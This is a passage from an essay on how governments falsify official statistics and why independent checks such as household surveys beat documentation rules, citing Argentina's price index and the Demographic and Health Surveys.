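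Checks can make records worse, as when Meritown's staff forged theirs because an inspection was coming. Rules that mainly require documents, such as Article 10, could also lead an agency to forge records if it lacks the staff to check its data and is afraid to admit it.

One reply is that the average does not show who bears the error. An outdated survey may misstate poverty in either direction, but a government that falsifies poverty figures will usually understate them, and it will do so where people most need help. Argentina also shows that capacity is not always the problem. Its statistical office had a competent price team until the government removed it, and more money for the office in 2008 would have made the price index more precise but still false. Nobody can know whether a country's main fault is weak capacity or dishonesty without checking at least some figures against independent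 evidence.

Checking official figures takes much less away from data collection when the check itself produces new data. The Demographic and Health Surveys gave poor countries new data and also helped expose inflated vaccination reports. A government short of statisticians would do better to pay for similar interviews, with outsiders choosing the sample, than to have its AI developers fill in forms about where their data came from.
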